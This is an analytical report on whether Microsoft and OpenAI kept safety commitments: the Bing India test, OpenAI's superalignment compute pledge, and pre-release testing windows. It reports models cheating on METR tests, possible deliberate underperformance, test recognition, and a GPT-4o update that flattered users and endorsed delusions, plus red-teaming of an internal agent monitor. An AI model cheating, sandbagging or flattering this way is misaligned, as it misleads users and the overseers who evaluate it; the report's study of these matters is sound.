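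McCauley also testified about a false claim of legal clearance. According to Sarkari Forms, which republished a news report on her deposition, she described the launch of GPT-4 Turbo in India. That account probably merges two incidents, because OpenAI did not announce GPT-4 Turbo until November 2023, a year after the complaints about Sydney. Her testimony is therefore stronger evidence for the wider charge that Altman misled people about reviews than for any particular version of the India story. McCauley had also voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, so she was not a neutral witness.

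The TechCrunch story *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* counts the India test among the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal. OpenAI, in a summary of a law firm's review quoted by Fortune (2024), said the dismissal "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". Both accounts could be right if the directors cared less about the danger of the test than about hearing of it from someone other than Altman.

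### The case for learning in public

Microsoft executives defended the preview as a way to find faults that laboratory tests would not reveal. NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes Yusuf Mehdi, a vice president, as saying, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Roose that problems like those in his conversation would be "impossible to discover in the lab". The Decoder argued more broadly that large models may benefit society only if companies develop them together with the public.

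This defence has some merit. A large group of users will try things that a test team has not thought of. Microsoft limited access at first so that it could fix problems before a wider release, and it used what it learned.

But Scott's remark does not fit the history of Sydney. The India trial had already taken the chatbot out of the laboratory, and Microsoft had missed Gupta's report of much the same behaviour. A company can learn from public testing only if someone reads the complaints, and Parakhin's correction suggests that nobody senior had. The general risk was not new to Microsoft either. In 2016 users had provoked its Twitter chatbot Tay into posting racist messages, and the company took Tay offline in less than 24 hours. Scott described that failure as a spur to solve such problems.

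Public testing also depends on telling people what they are testing. Semafor criticised Microsoft for not initially disclosing the India trial or its findings, arguing that Microsoft's own transparency principle required at least that much. Users of the February preview did know they were trying something new, but not that it was GPT-4.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, later objected to gradual releases in general. He told Fortune (2025) that they may expose the world to harmful behaviour before developers have fully dealt with it. In Bing's case the known harm was mostly distress and embarrassment, and Microsoft could change the product overnight. The same approach would be much harder to defend for a model that could help someone build a weapon, because a fix after the first misuse would come too late. Whether a preview is acceptable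 depends on how bad its worst plausible result would be. Someone has to judge that before release, and in India Microsoft skipped the board responsible for doing so.

### What the caps on conversation length show

Microsoft quickly added the caps, a safeguard that had been missing at launch. A limit on turns requires no new research, and Microsoft could have launched with one if it had followed up the Indian complaints and tested longer conversations. Its 2023 paper lists the limit alongside content filters and links to sources as steps it took to manage risk in Bing chat, but doesn't mention that the limit came after the failures. The caps left the model's underlying faults unfixed and only gave them less time to develop in a conversation.

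Still, Microsoft deserves some credit for responding quickly. It capped the length of conversations while it was trying to catch up with ChatGPT, even though long conversations were part of what distinguished a chatbot from a search engine. But bad publicity gave it a commercial reason to act, so the caps are only modest evidence that it would put safety first without public scrutiny.

### Outcome

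Microsoft broke the rule on joint review when it ran an early GPT-4 in India without the Deployment Safety Board's approval. The company did not publish its fullest account of the board until 2023, so the rule may have been internal at the time of the test and not yet a public commitment. ChatGPT's release probably did not cause the breach. If Gupta was talking to the GPT-4 version, which nobody has confirmed, the test began before ChatGPT came out, and Microsoft skipped the review without the pressure that Google faced a few weeks later.

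Microsoft's compliance with its Responsible AI Standard at the February launch **cannot be checked**. The company says it assessed the risks and a board approved the model, but outsiders would need to see the assessment and the approval to confirm this. The chatbot's behaviour alone does not prove a breach. Altman's alleged statements to the directors were private, so this report does not code them as a public commitment.

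Microsoft was still announcing safety rules in September 2026, when it published a draft code of conduct under which its AI must never resist correction or shutdown, according to Hindustan Times' *'Never resist correction, shutdown'* (2026). The next month its president, Brad Smith, called for "real and effective" safety standards across the industry, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards* (2026).

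## OpenAI's pledge of computing power for superalignment

On 5 July 2023, seven months after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI promised in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Google and Microsoft had promised reviews before launch, which take time, but OpenAI's promise required chips that it also needed to run ChatGPT and train its next models. The company set up a Superalignment team to lead the work and dissolved it ten months later.

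### What the team was for

Alignment is the task of making an AI system do what people intend. In 2023 developers relied mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which works only while the people rating a model's answers can tell good ones from bad. Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, expected the method to fail as models improved. A future model might write an entire codebase and hide a flaw in it that no rater would spot. Raters would then give the same scores to a model that was trying to help and one that was only pretending to.

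Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist. They gave themselves four years, until mid-2027. They wanted to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, make sure they could trust it, and then run it at scale to work on aligning superintelligence. They planned to train AI systems to help people find faults in other systems' work, and to study whether good behaviour learned on easy tasks carries over to hard ones. They would also deliberately train some models to misbehave, to check that their tests could catch the worst cases.

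Almost every part of this plan needed a lot of compute. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike said the strategy was to "turn compute into alignment". OpenAI had already used GPT-4 to draft explanations of individual neurons in the much older and smaller GPT-2, and doing the same for a large model would take far more chips. If the automated researcher worked, OpenAI could get more research by running more of it. The human team could stay small. It had about 20 people in July 2023, and Leike thought it unlikely to pass a hundred.

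Leike told Filan that OpenAI wanted to pledge a large enough share of its computing power to show it was serious, but that a much larger share might have left it unable to keep training frontier models. He thought it plausible that the pledge exceeded all other investment in alignment combined. The New Yorker investigation of April 2026 put the pledge's potential value at more than a billion dollars.

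The pledge also helped OpenAI compete for staff. According to New Yorker passages quoted by Mowshowitz, Altman first talked about endowing a prize for alignment research but later favoured a team inside OpenAI. Leike told the magazine, "It was a pretty effective retention tool." Competition may therefore have helped produce the pledge as well as undermine it.

### How much compute OpenAI had promised

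Leike told Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for the careers-advice group 80,000 Hours, that "secured" covered all the compute OpenAI had in July 2023 and everything it had on order. The pledge therefore included chips that were not yet running but excluded later orders. Leike did not promise that the share would stay at 20% as OpenAI bought more. Many people missed this, including Wiblin, who introduced the project as receiving over 20% of OpenAI's computational resources.

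The phrase "over the next four years" caused more confusion. According to one person familiar with the team, cited in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), OpenAI never set clear metrics for the pledge. The team did not know whether it would get 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

To illustrate how far apart these readings are, suppose OpenAI had secured 100 hypothetical units of compute by July 2023 and its total compute tripled every year. The percentages are shares of each year's total.

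| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 (100 units) | Year 2 (300) | Year 3 (900) | Year 4 (2,700) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Tripling is a cautious assumption. OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), reported in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that the company had 0.2 gigawatts of compute in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Those figures roughly triple each year, but they measure electrical power, and newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year after accounting for better hardware. At that rate, 20 units would be 0.3% of the total in year four.

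The most natural reading is 20 units every year, because a company that dedicates a fifth of its machines to a project for four years would be expected to leave them there for all four. On that reading, OpenAI owed 80 units in total, or 2% of all the computing power it would have over the period. On the other two readings, it owed 20 units, or 0.5%. The 20% pledge could therefore mean totals that differed by a factor of four, and first-year amounts that differed by a factor of twenty.

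Spending most of the compute late was arguably reasonable. Leike told Wiblin that none of the team's existing methods was ready to run at scale, and he told Filan that the team still had a lot of work to do on how to spend the compute wisely. The team would have needed the most chips when the automated researcher arrived, which was scheduled for about the third year. A low figure for the first year would then reflect sensible planning. But this defends OpenAI only if the team had as much compute as it could use in the meantime.

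### The refused requests

Half a dozen people familiar with the superalignment team's work told Kahn that OpenAI never gave it anything close to 20% of the compute secured by July 2023. They said the team received an ordinary allocation in a budget that the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request extra "flex" compute between budgets, but senior managers routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

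The team still did some research. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker model successfully supervised a stronger one, a small-scale version of people supervising a superintelligence. One of Kahn's sources said the team couldn't pursue more ambitious ideas because it lacked compute.

The New Yorker later reported that four people who had worked on or closely with the superalignment team put its actual resources at 1% to 2% of the company's compute. One researcher said most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, with its worst chips. Researchers believed the company was saving better hardware for work that made money, but OpenAI disputes this.

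That figure is a share of OpenAI's compute at the time, not of the July 2023 base. If the company's compute had doubled in the meantime, 2% would equal four of the illustrative units, which is less than the five that an even split of the smaller total requires and far below 20. Such a number fits only the reading that puts most of the pledge in the fourth year.

All but a few of these sources are anonymous, and Kahn's six may overlap with the magazine's four. Their claims are still stronger evidence than such sourcing would normally provide, because the sources agree on the main point, Leike supported them under his own name, and the anonymous sources had a good reason to hide theirs. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back the vested equity of former staff who criticised it, though Altman said that OpenAI had never done so and that he was embarrassed by the provision.

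### The resignations and the end of the team

Sutskever left OpenAI in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. On 17 May Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and was sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI then told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company.

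Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, gave the same explanation in testimony to the US Senate that September, writing that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed to be successful". Other teams lost people too. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) reported an estimate by Kokotajlo, the former governance researcher, that nearly half of the employees who once focused on the long-term risks of AI had left within several months. Kokotajlo was a critic of OpenAI and his count was rough, but departures on nearly that scale would have left the company with far fewer people able to use the promised compute for its stated purpose.

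In a joint reply, Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and wrote that the company needed to keep raising its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". They did not defend OpenAI's record on the 20% pledge in the remarks that Kahn reported. In describing future safety work, they emphasized testing models under development much more than theoretical methods for controlling later, more powerful ones. This nearly reversed the priorities OpenAI had announced in July 2023, when it created the team to work on alignment problems that current models did not yet pose.

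### Why the compute did not arrive

OpenAI had profitable uses for every chip. Friar called compute the scarcest resource in AI and wrote that more of it between 2023 and 2025 would have brought customers and revenue faster. What the pledge might have cost can be estimated very roughly from her figures. In 2023 OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of compute and annualised revenue of $2 billion. If revenue rises in proportion to compute, as she suggests, a fifth of that capacity corresponds to about $400 million a year. The true figure could be much lower, because OpenAI used part of its compute for research rather than serving customers. The team was competing for chips with the training of new models as well as with ChatGPT's users.

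But OpenAI knew most of this when it made the pledge. ChatGPT was already a huge success, and Leike's explanation of why the share was no higher than 20% shows he had considered the needs of frontier training. OpenAI made its pledge during the chatbot race, unlike Google, which wrote its AI Principles before the race began.

Staff also pointed to the board crisis of November 2023, when the directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman. Former directors testified at a 2026 trial that they had acted because of a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman, asked at the same trial whether he was completely trustworthy, answered "I believe so". Sutskever, one of the directors, voted to dismiss Altman and gave him the news. When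 OpenAI's staff rebelled, Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Altman returned as chief executive, and Sutskever and several other directors left the board.

Kahn's sources said that Sutskever remained an employee until May but never went back to work, and that he had no role in directing the team after November. They described him as the only member with enough influence inside the company to win arguments over the team's compute. Five of the sources said the compute shortage grew worse after the crisis.

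Another source told Kahn that the shortage had troubled the team from the start. Both accounts can be true, since an allocation that was too small in September could have become even harder to increase in December. According to the New Yorker, when Leike complained to Murati about the missing compute, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Her reported remark suggests that the initial shortage mattered more. If she said this and was right, Sutskever's influence might have won the team a larger allocation, but not the amount OpenAI had announced.

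Sutskever's position may also have been weaker in July 2023 than it looked. According to RTÉ, he testified that he had spent about a year collecting evidence for the directors that Altman had shown a "consistent pattern of lying". If that year ended with Altman's dismissal, Sutskever was already building a case against him when OpenAI announced the team. Altman may not have known, but the pledge was fragile from the start because it depended on their alliance.

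OpenAI most likely pledged a large amount of computing power without ever reserving the chips. The team then had to compete for compute each quarter against projects with a clearer commercial return, and after November it did so without Sutskever. The board crisis worsened the shortage but probably did not cause it.

### What OpenAI told the senators

On 22 July 2024 five US senators wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety and employment practices. They first asked whether the company would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). They also asked what steps it was taking to do so or, if it did not plan to honour the commitment, what percentage it was dedicating.

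OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied in a letter that the company would continue to uphold the promise, NDTV reported. OpenAI described the pledge there as at least 20% of the computing resources it had secured, for AI safety "over a multi-year period". It said it had always intended these resources for safety efforts across the company, "not just to a specific team". OpenAI gave no figure in that passage for how much it had used so far. On 1 August Altman wrote much the same on X, referring to "safety efforts across the entire company", Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* reported.

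OpenAI was right that it had not reserved the compute for one team. The original announcement called the Superalignment team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" but added that "we expect many teams to contribute". Leike had told Wiblin in 2023, before the dispute, that the compute was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team". He imagined that his team might develop a method and another team might use most of the chips to scale it up. Critics who say that OpenAI promised all 20% to the Superalignment team therefore overstate their case, but the announcement invited that reading because a sentence in its opening lines both introduced the new team and dedicated the compute to "this effort".

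The claim that the pledge covered safety in general is much harder to defend. In 2023 OpenAI dedicated the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It also wrote that the new team's work was "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, and listed misuse, disinformation and bias among the risks it was already handling elsewhere. The senators had used the broad term "AI safety", which may have made it easier for Altman to answer in broad terms, but he also attributed that broad meaning to what OpenAI had said "last july".

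The difference could amount to a great deal of compute. Leike told Filan in 2023 that probably more than a hundred people, and perhaps hundreds, were already working on aligning OpenAI's current products. A company has to do much of that work anyway, because customers will not pay for a chatbot that ignores instructions or insults them. If such work counts toward the 20%, OpenAI could meet its pledge without running any additional experiments on superintelligence.

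Altman's post also left out the words "secured to date", so a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI was giving safety a fifth of all its compute in 2024. By then, the original pledge might have amounted to 6.7% or 1.7% of the total, or even less.

### Outcome

OpenAI **narrowed or reinterpreted** its pledge of computing power for superalignment. The company says it still stands by the pledge, but it now counts more kinds of work toward it, so the pledge requires less additional research on superintelligence.

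The evidence doesn't show that OpenAI broke its pledge. The four years run until July 2027, OpenAI never published a yearly schedule, and compute used by other teams for superintelligence alignment would count too. To check the total, outsiders would need to know how much compute OpenAI had secured in July 2023 and how much it has since used on that problem. According to Tech Brew's account of the New Yorker investigation, when the magazine asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing." The reply is discouraging, but one person's offhand remark is poor evidence about a whole company's research.

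In August 2026, OpenAI said that new monitoring of its riskiest work added about 20% to the compute needed for that work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. This percentage applies only to the monitored work, not to OpenAI's total compute, so it cannot be compared with the 2023 pledge.

OpenAI may still meet the most lenient version of its promise by giving up little compute. In the illustration, delivering all 20 units in the fourth year would take only 0.7% of that year's compute. But the team had planned to settle on its main techniques by mid-2025 and to have its automated researcher mostly finished by mid-2026, so compute that arrived in 2027 would be too late for either. OpenAI disbanded the team in the first year, when giving up a fifth of its chips would have been a real sacrifice.

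## Time allowed for safety testing before release

Safety work at OpenAI competed for time as well as for chips. Each extra week of testing before a model's release gives rivals another week to win customers with newer products. In July 2023, OpenAI and other developers promised the White House to test new models before release, but did not specify for how long. OpenAI had spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4. By April 2025, some testers of its o3 model reportedly had less than a week.

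### What evaluators do with the time

Evaluators first try to find the most dangerous things a model can do, a process they call elicitation. A model may fail at a task that it could manage with better tools or instructions, so evaluators give it software for running commands, rewrite their prompts and let it try many times. They may use a "helpful-only" version, trained to answer everything, so that refusals do not hide an ability. They may also fine-tune the model (train it further on specialised material) to see what a determined group could teach it. OpenAI (2025) described the results in its o3 and o4-mini system card as a lower bound, because more effort might have revealed more ability.

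After a test, evaluators have to work out why the model failed or succeeded. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. Its staff read the failed attempts and found seven faulty tasks. Excluding them raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR also checked 385 attempts for cheating, in which a model exploits a flaw in the test instead of doing the work. An AI monitor flagged 27 attempts, and people confirmed 14 of them as cheating. Counting those 14 as successes would have raised the estimate by about an hour.

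Evaluators also test the model's safeguards by trying to get it to help with requests it should refuse. When they succeed, the developer changes the model or adds a filter, and the evaluators have to test again because a fix may block one wording of a request but not another. If the testing period allows only one round, nobody outside the company checks the fix.

### What automation can shorten

A developer can run a fixed set of questions overnight and compare the scores with its previous model's. OpenAI ran automated tests throughout o3's training and repeated them on the versions it was considering for launch. AI monitors also save reading time, as METR's did when it reduced the number of attempts people had to read from 385 to 27.

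Other steps are harder to shorten. Fine-tuning a model for dangerous abilities requires custom datasets and outside experts. People have to write new tests when the old ones become too easy, and some tests need human scores for comparison. For one biology test, OpenAI recruited 19 scientists with doctorates and laboratory experience. It can reuse their scores for later models until the test becomes too easy. Testers who attack the model also need time to think of new approaches.

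Better models can lengthen the part of testing that people do. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, with a plausible range from 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of these figures robust. It based its conclusion that the model was not far ahead of its rivals on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

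### Why an earlier version is weaker evidence

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from some point in its development. Outside evaluators often receive one because the final model does not exist until shortly before launch. OpenAI says it has supported independent testing of "early model checkpoints" since GPT-4. Further training can add abilities or change how reliably a model refuses harmful requests, so a reassuring result for a checkpoint applies to the released model only if the two are very similar. A developer can compare the two by running its automated tests on both, but this will miss any change the tests do not measure.

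METR's two-week evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is an example of how testing time can shrink in practice. According to its log, METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November, and learned on 11 November that the second was the final one. The next day, it was told that a bug might have affected that checkpoint's results and that it should ideally rerun the tests. METR collected most of its published results after this warning. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November, about two days after the warning.

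Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the final version comes too late for dangers that arise while a company is using a model internally. Its example was a 2026 incident involving an OpenAI model and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo traced the incident to a much earlier stage of development. It also warned that models may recognise a test and behave differently. Evaluators need early versions so that there is still time to fix what they find, and the final version because that is what people will use, but a short window makes it hard to test both properly.

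### GPT-4o: the launch date came first

OpenAI's leaders set a May 2024 launch date for GPT-4o before the company's preparedness team began testing the model for catastrophic risks. By then, OpenAI had also invited employees to a launch party, according to three people quoted in a Washington Post report that the Sun Journal reprinted. The team did its tests in one week. One of the three people said, "We basically failed at the process."

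A representative of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed" but said that a week was enough to complete the tests. In April he had agreed with OpenAI's leaders, including Mira Murati, that if the tests found anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed for weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that the group would have little time to analyse them.

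The fallback plan is a good answer to the charge that a fixed date made the tests meaningless, because OpenAI could have released a tested substitute on schedule if the model had clearly failed. The plan would have been less useful if the results had been ambiguous, because the advisers would have needed more time to understand them and the launch date left very little. Employees expected the model to pass, so the launch was not a strong test of how OpenAI would have handled bad results.

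The week also covered only part of the testing. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4o system card that more than 100 outside red teamers, people who attack a system to find its faults, had access to successive versions from early March to late June 2024. They had far longer than a week, but some of their work came after the launch. OpenAI partly allowed for this by delaying some of the model's multimedia features.

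Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners" but recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had committed to allowing more time for the process in future.

### The Financial Times investigation

On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing times from months to days. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). They said that staff and outside groups had recently had only days for their evaluations, and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that some testing periods were shorter than a week. Sources said OpenAI was hurrying because of competition with Meta, Google and xAI. One person testing o3 said that OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology was less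 important, and called the new approach "reckless".

According to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, someone familiar with GPT-4's testing said that evaluators discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. This is the best argument for long testing periods, since a team with one week would presumably have missed them. OpenAI could fairly answer that testers can write a test for a known danger and run it on the next model's first day. But o3 was a newer kind of model that reasoned at length before answering, so nobody could be sure that the list of dangers drawn up for older models was complete.

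Another complaint concerned OpenAI's commitment to fine-tune its models to check whether someone could adapt them for misuse, such as making biological weapons. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the Financial Times found that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini included a result for a fine-tuned GPT-4o but none for fine-tuned versions of newer models.

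The o3 system card, published five days after the article, only partly answered this complaint. In it, OpenAI wrote that it had used custom training where relevant, and gave the helpful-only version as its example. Removing a model's refusals shows what it can already do, but not what someone could add by fine-tuning it on biology. OpenAI told the newspaper that there was no standard requirement for fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and was open about its methods. OpenAI's own rules on such tests were in its Preparedness Framework.

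A former technical employee also called it bad practice to test checkpoints and then release a different model. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were almost identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said it had shortened the process by automating some tests.

OpenAI defended the shorter testing times as efficient and did not deny them, so the article's central claim is fairly secure, although its sources were mostly anonymous. But "six months to days" exaggerates the change. The six months for GPT-4 covered all the testing and the adjustments between tests, while the days for o3 refer to how long some testers had. Others had longer, including METR, which worked on o3 for 15 days.

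### Testing windows by model

| Model and release | Who tested | Version | Time | Limits and problems | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | OpenAI and outside testers | Early checkpoints for outside evaluators | About six months in all | Some dangerous capabilities found only after two months | Windows Central, OpenAI |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI's preparedness team | New version, with an older one in reserve | One week | Little time for advisers to analyse results | Sun Journal |
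| GPT-4o, May 2024 | More than 100 outside red teamers | Successive snapshots | Early March to late June 2024 | Testing continued after launch | OpenAI |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | Earlier checkpoint | Access one week before release | Access only to a version that later changed | METR |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | Earlier checkpoints | 15 days | Only limited assurances possible; hidden underperformance might go unnoticed | OpenAI |
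| o3, April 2025 | Some staff and outside groups | Checkpoints, by some accounts | Days, in some cases under a week | Less time to find and reduce dangers | City AM, The Decoder |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Early checkpoint, then the final one | Two weeks | Did not verify OpenAI's assurances; could not rule out deliberate underperformance | METR |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Final checkpoint and a version without guardrails | Not stated | No robust measurement of capability | METR |

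These testing periods do not shrink steadily, and their length is a poor guide to how much evaluators could learn, because better access to a model can be more useful than another week of testing it from outside. In September 2024 METR found that OpenAI's o1-preview did no better than existing models on its tasks, but it could not confidently set an upper limit on what the model could do. According to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said that OpenAI gave outside evaluators much more access than usual for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and that this allowed a more meaningful evaluation. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming, and obtained OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions it would otherwise have had to guess at.

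OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR wrote that it had changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that the public should not treat its work as formal oversight.

Comparable figures for other developers are scarce. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists exercises on several of Anthropic's models and gives their dates, but not the number of days METR's staff had. OpenAI appears most often in the table partly because its employees talked to journalists and its evaluators published their testing dates, so the table does not show that OpenAI tested less than its rivals.

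### The update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, two weeks after the Financial Times article, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered people and agreed with almost anything. Users reported that it endorsed delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat (2025). By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

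On 2 May 2025, OpenAI published an unusually frank review of a model update, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. OpenAI had trained the updated model partly on a new score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings can favour flattery because people often like to hear that they are right. OpenAI believed that the new score, combined with other changes, had weakened the main score, which had kept flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

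Before the launch, the automated tests looked good, and most of the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not specifically report flattery. OpenAI had been discussing flattery as a risk for some time but had no test for it in the release process. It launched the update because of the favourable results, despite the testers' concerns, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

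More testing time might not have changed that decision, because the testers had enough time to notice a problem but OpenAI gave their impressions less weight than users' approval. Competition may have played a part, since a company that wants to keep its users has reason to release what they like, but OpenAI's review did not mention rivals or a deadline. The episode is better evidence of what OpenAI considered a reason to delay a release than of how much it rushed.

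OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the measurements looked good. It also promised to add tests for flattery, announce even subtle updates, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before launch. OpenAI limited the damage by restoring the old version within days, as Microsoft had by quickly capping Bing conversations.

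### Do small releases need less testing?

A company that releases many small updates can argue that each needs less testing than a big new model, because less has changed. OpenAI took this view in April 2025, saying that models increasingly change without full retraining and that it wanted automated tests that could keep pace, supplemented by deeper reviews (The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*). Anthropic reasoned similarly in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, where it supported its judgement of the model's risk partly by noting that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed.

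Independent evaluators accept the argument in some cases. METR had examined GPT-5 closely and found that modest further progress was unlikely to let models run AI research by themselves or survive on their own outside human control. It then treated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as a small step from GPT-5 and mainly checked whether the new model fitted the trend. This is a sensible use of two weeks, because repeating every test on every update would take staff away from looking for new problems.

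But small improvements add up. Seven updates that each raise an ability by 10% nearly double it, so a company that compares each model only with its predecessor may never see an alarming increase. METR guarded against this by returning to GPT-5 as its reference point and by estimating how far OpenAI's models might progress over the next six months.

Evaluators also can't easily tell that a new model is only a small improvement without testing it. METR had defined an incremental improvement partly by how much more capable the new model turned out to be, which is what evaluators are trying to find out. It recognised that this was circular and said it would in future define such improvements by elapsed time or growth in computing power.

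Comparison with an earlier model works reasonably well for abilities that grow along a measured trend, but it is much less reliable for behaviour, which a small change in training can shift for hundreds of millions of people at once. For example, OpenAI expected the update that made ChatGPT more flattering to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance, but later concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch.

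### Evaluators inside the companies, late 2026

Releases have since become more frequent. GPT-4o followed GPT-4 after fourteen months. In 2026 Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, and METR published the summary of its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 60 days later. A six-month test like GPT-4's would no longer finish before the next model came out.

One response is to examine companies continuously instead of rushing to finish testing before each launch. METR designed the exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a model was about to be released. Participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how they used and monitored them. In a separate project, which METR reported in October, one person from METR and one from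 Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities that a test of a finished model would not have revealed.

In September 2026 the leaders of several frontier developers promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving such access to a team of six from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions but can require it to remove certain sensitive information. Anthropic explained its reason for giving access in *An update on independent evaluators*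 (2026). The company could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, but evaluators could see that material and publish their reasoning about the risks.

Competition had earlier cut the time for testing, and under this arrangement it also limited what the public could learn from the results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings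 depended on the redacted material, but readers have to trust METR about what that material contained.

OpenAI's agreements with four outside groups, announced in November, give testers much more time than they had in most earlier testing windows but restrict what each group examines. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them or their successors. They will look at training and internal use as well as formal tests, and may publicly explain the limits of their access (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Staff from Transluce, a research group, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

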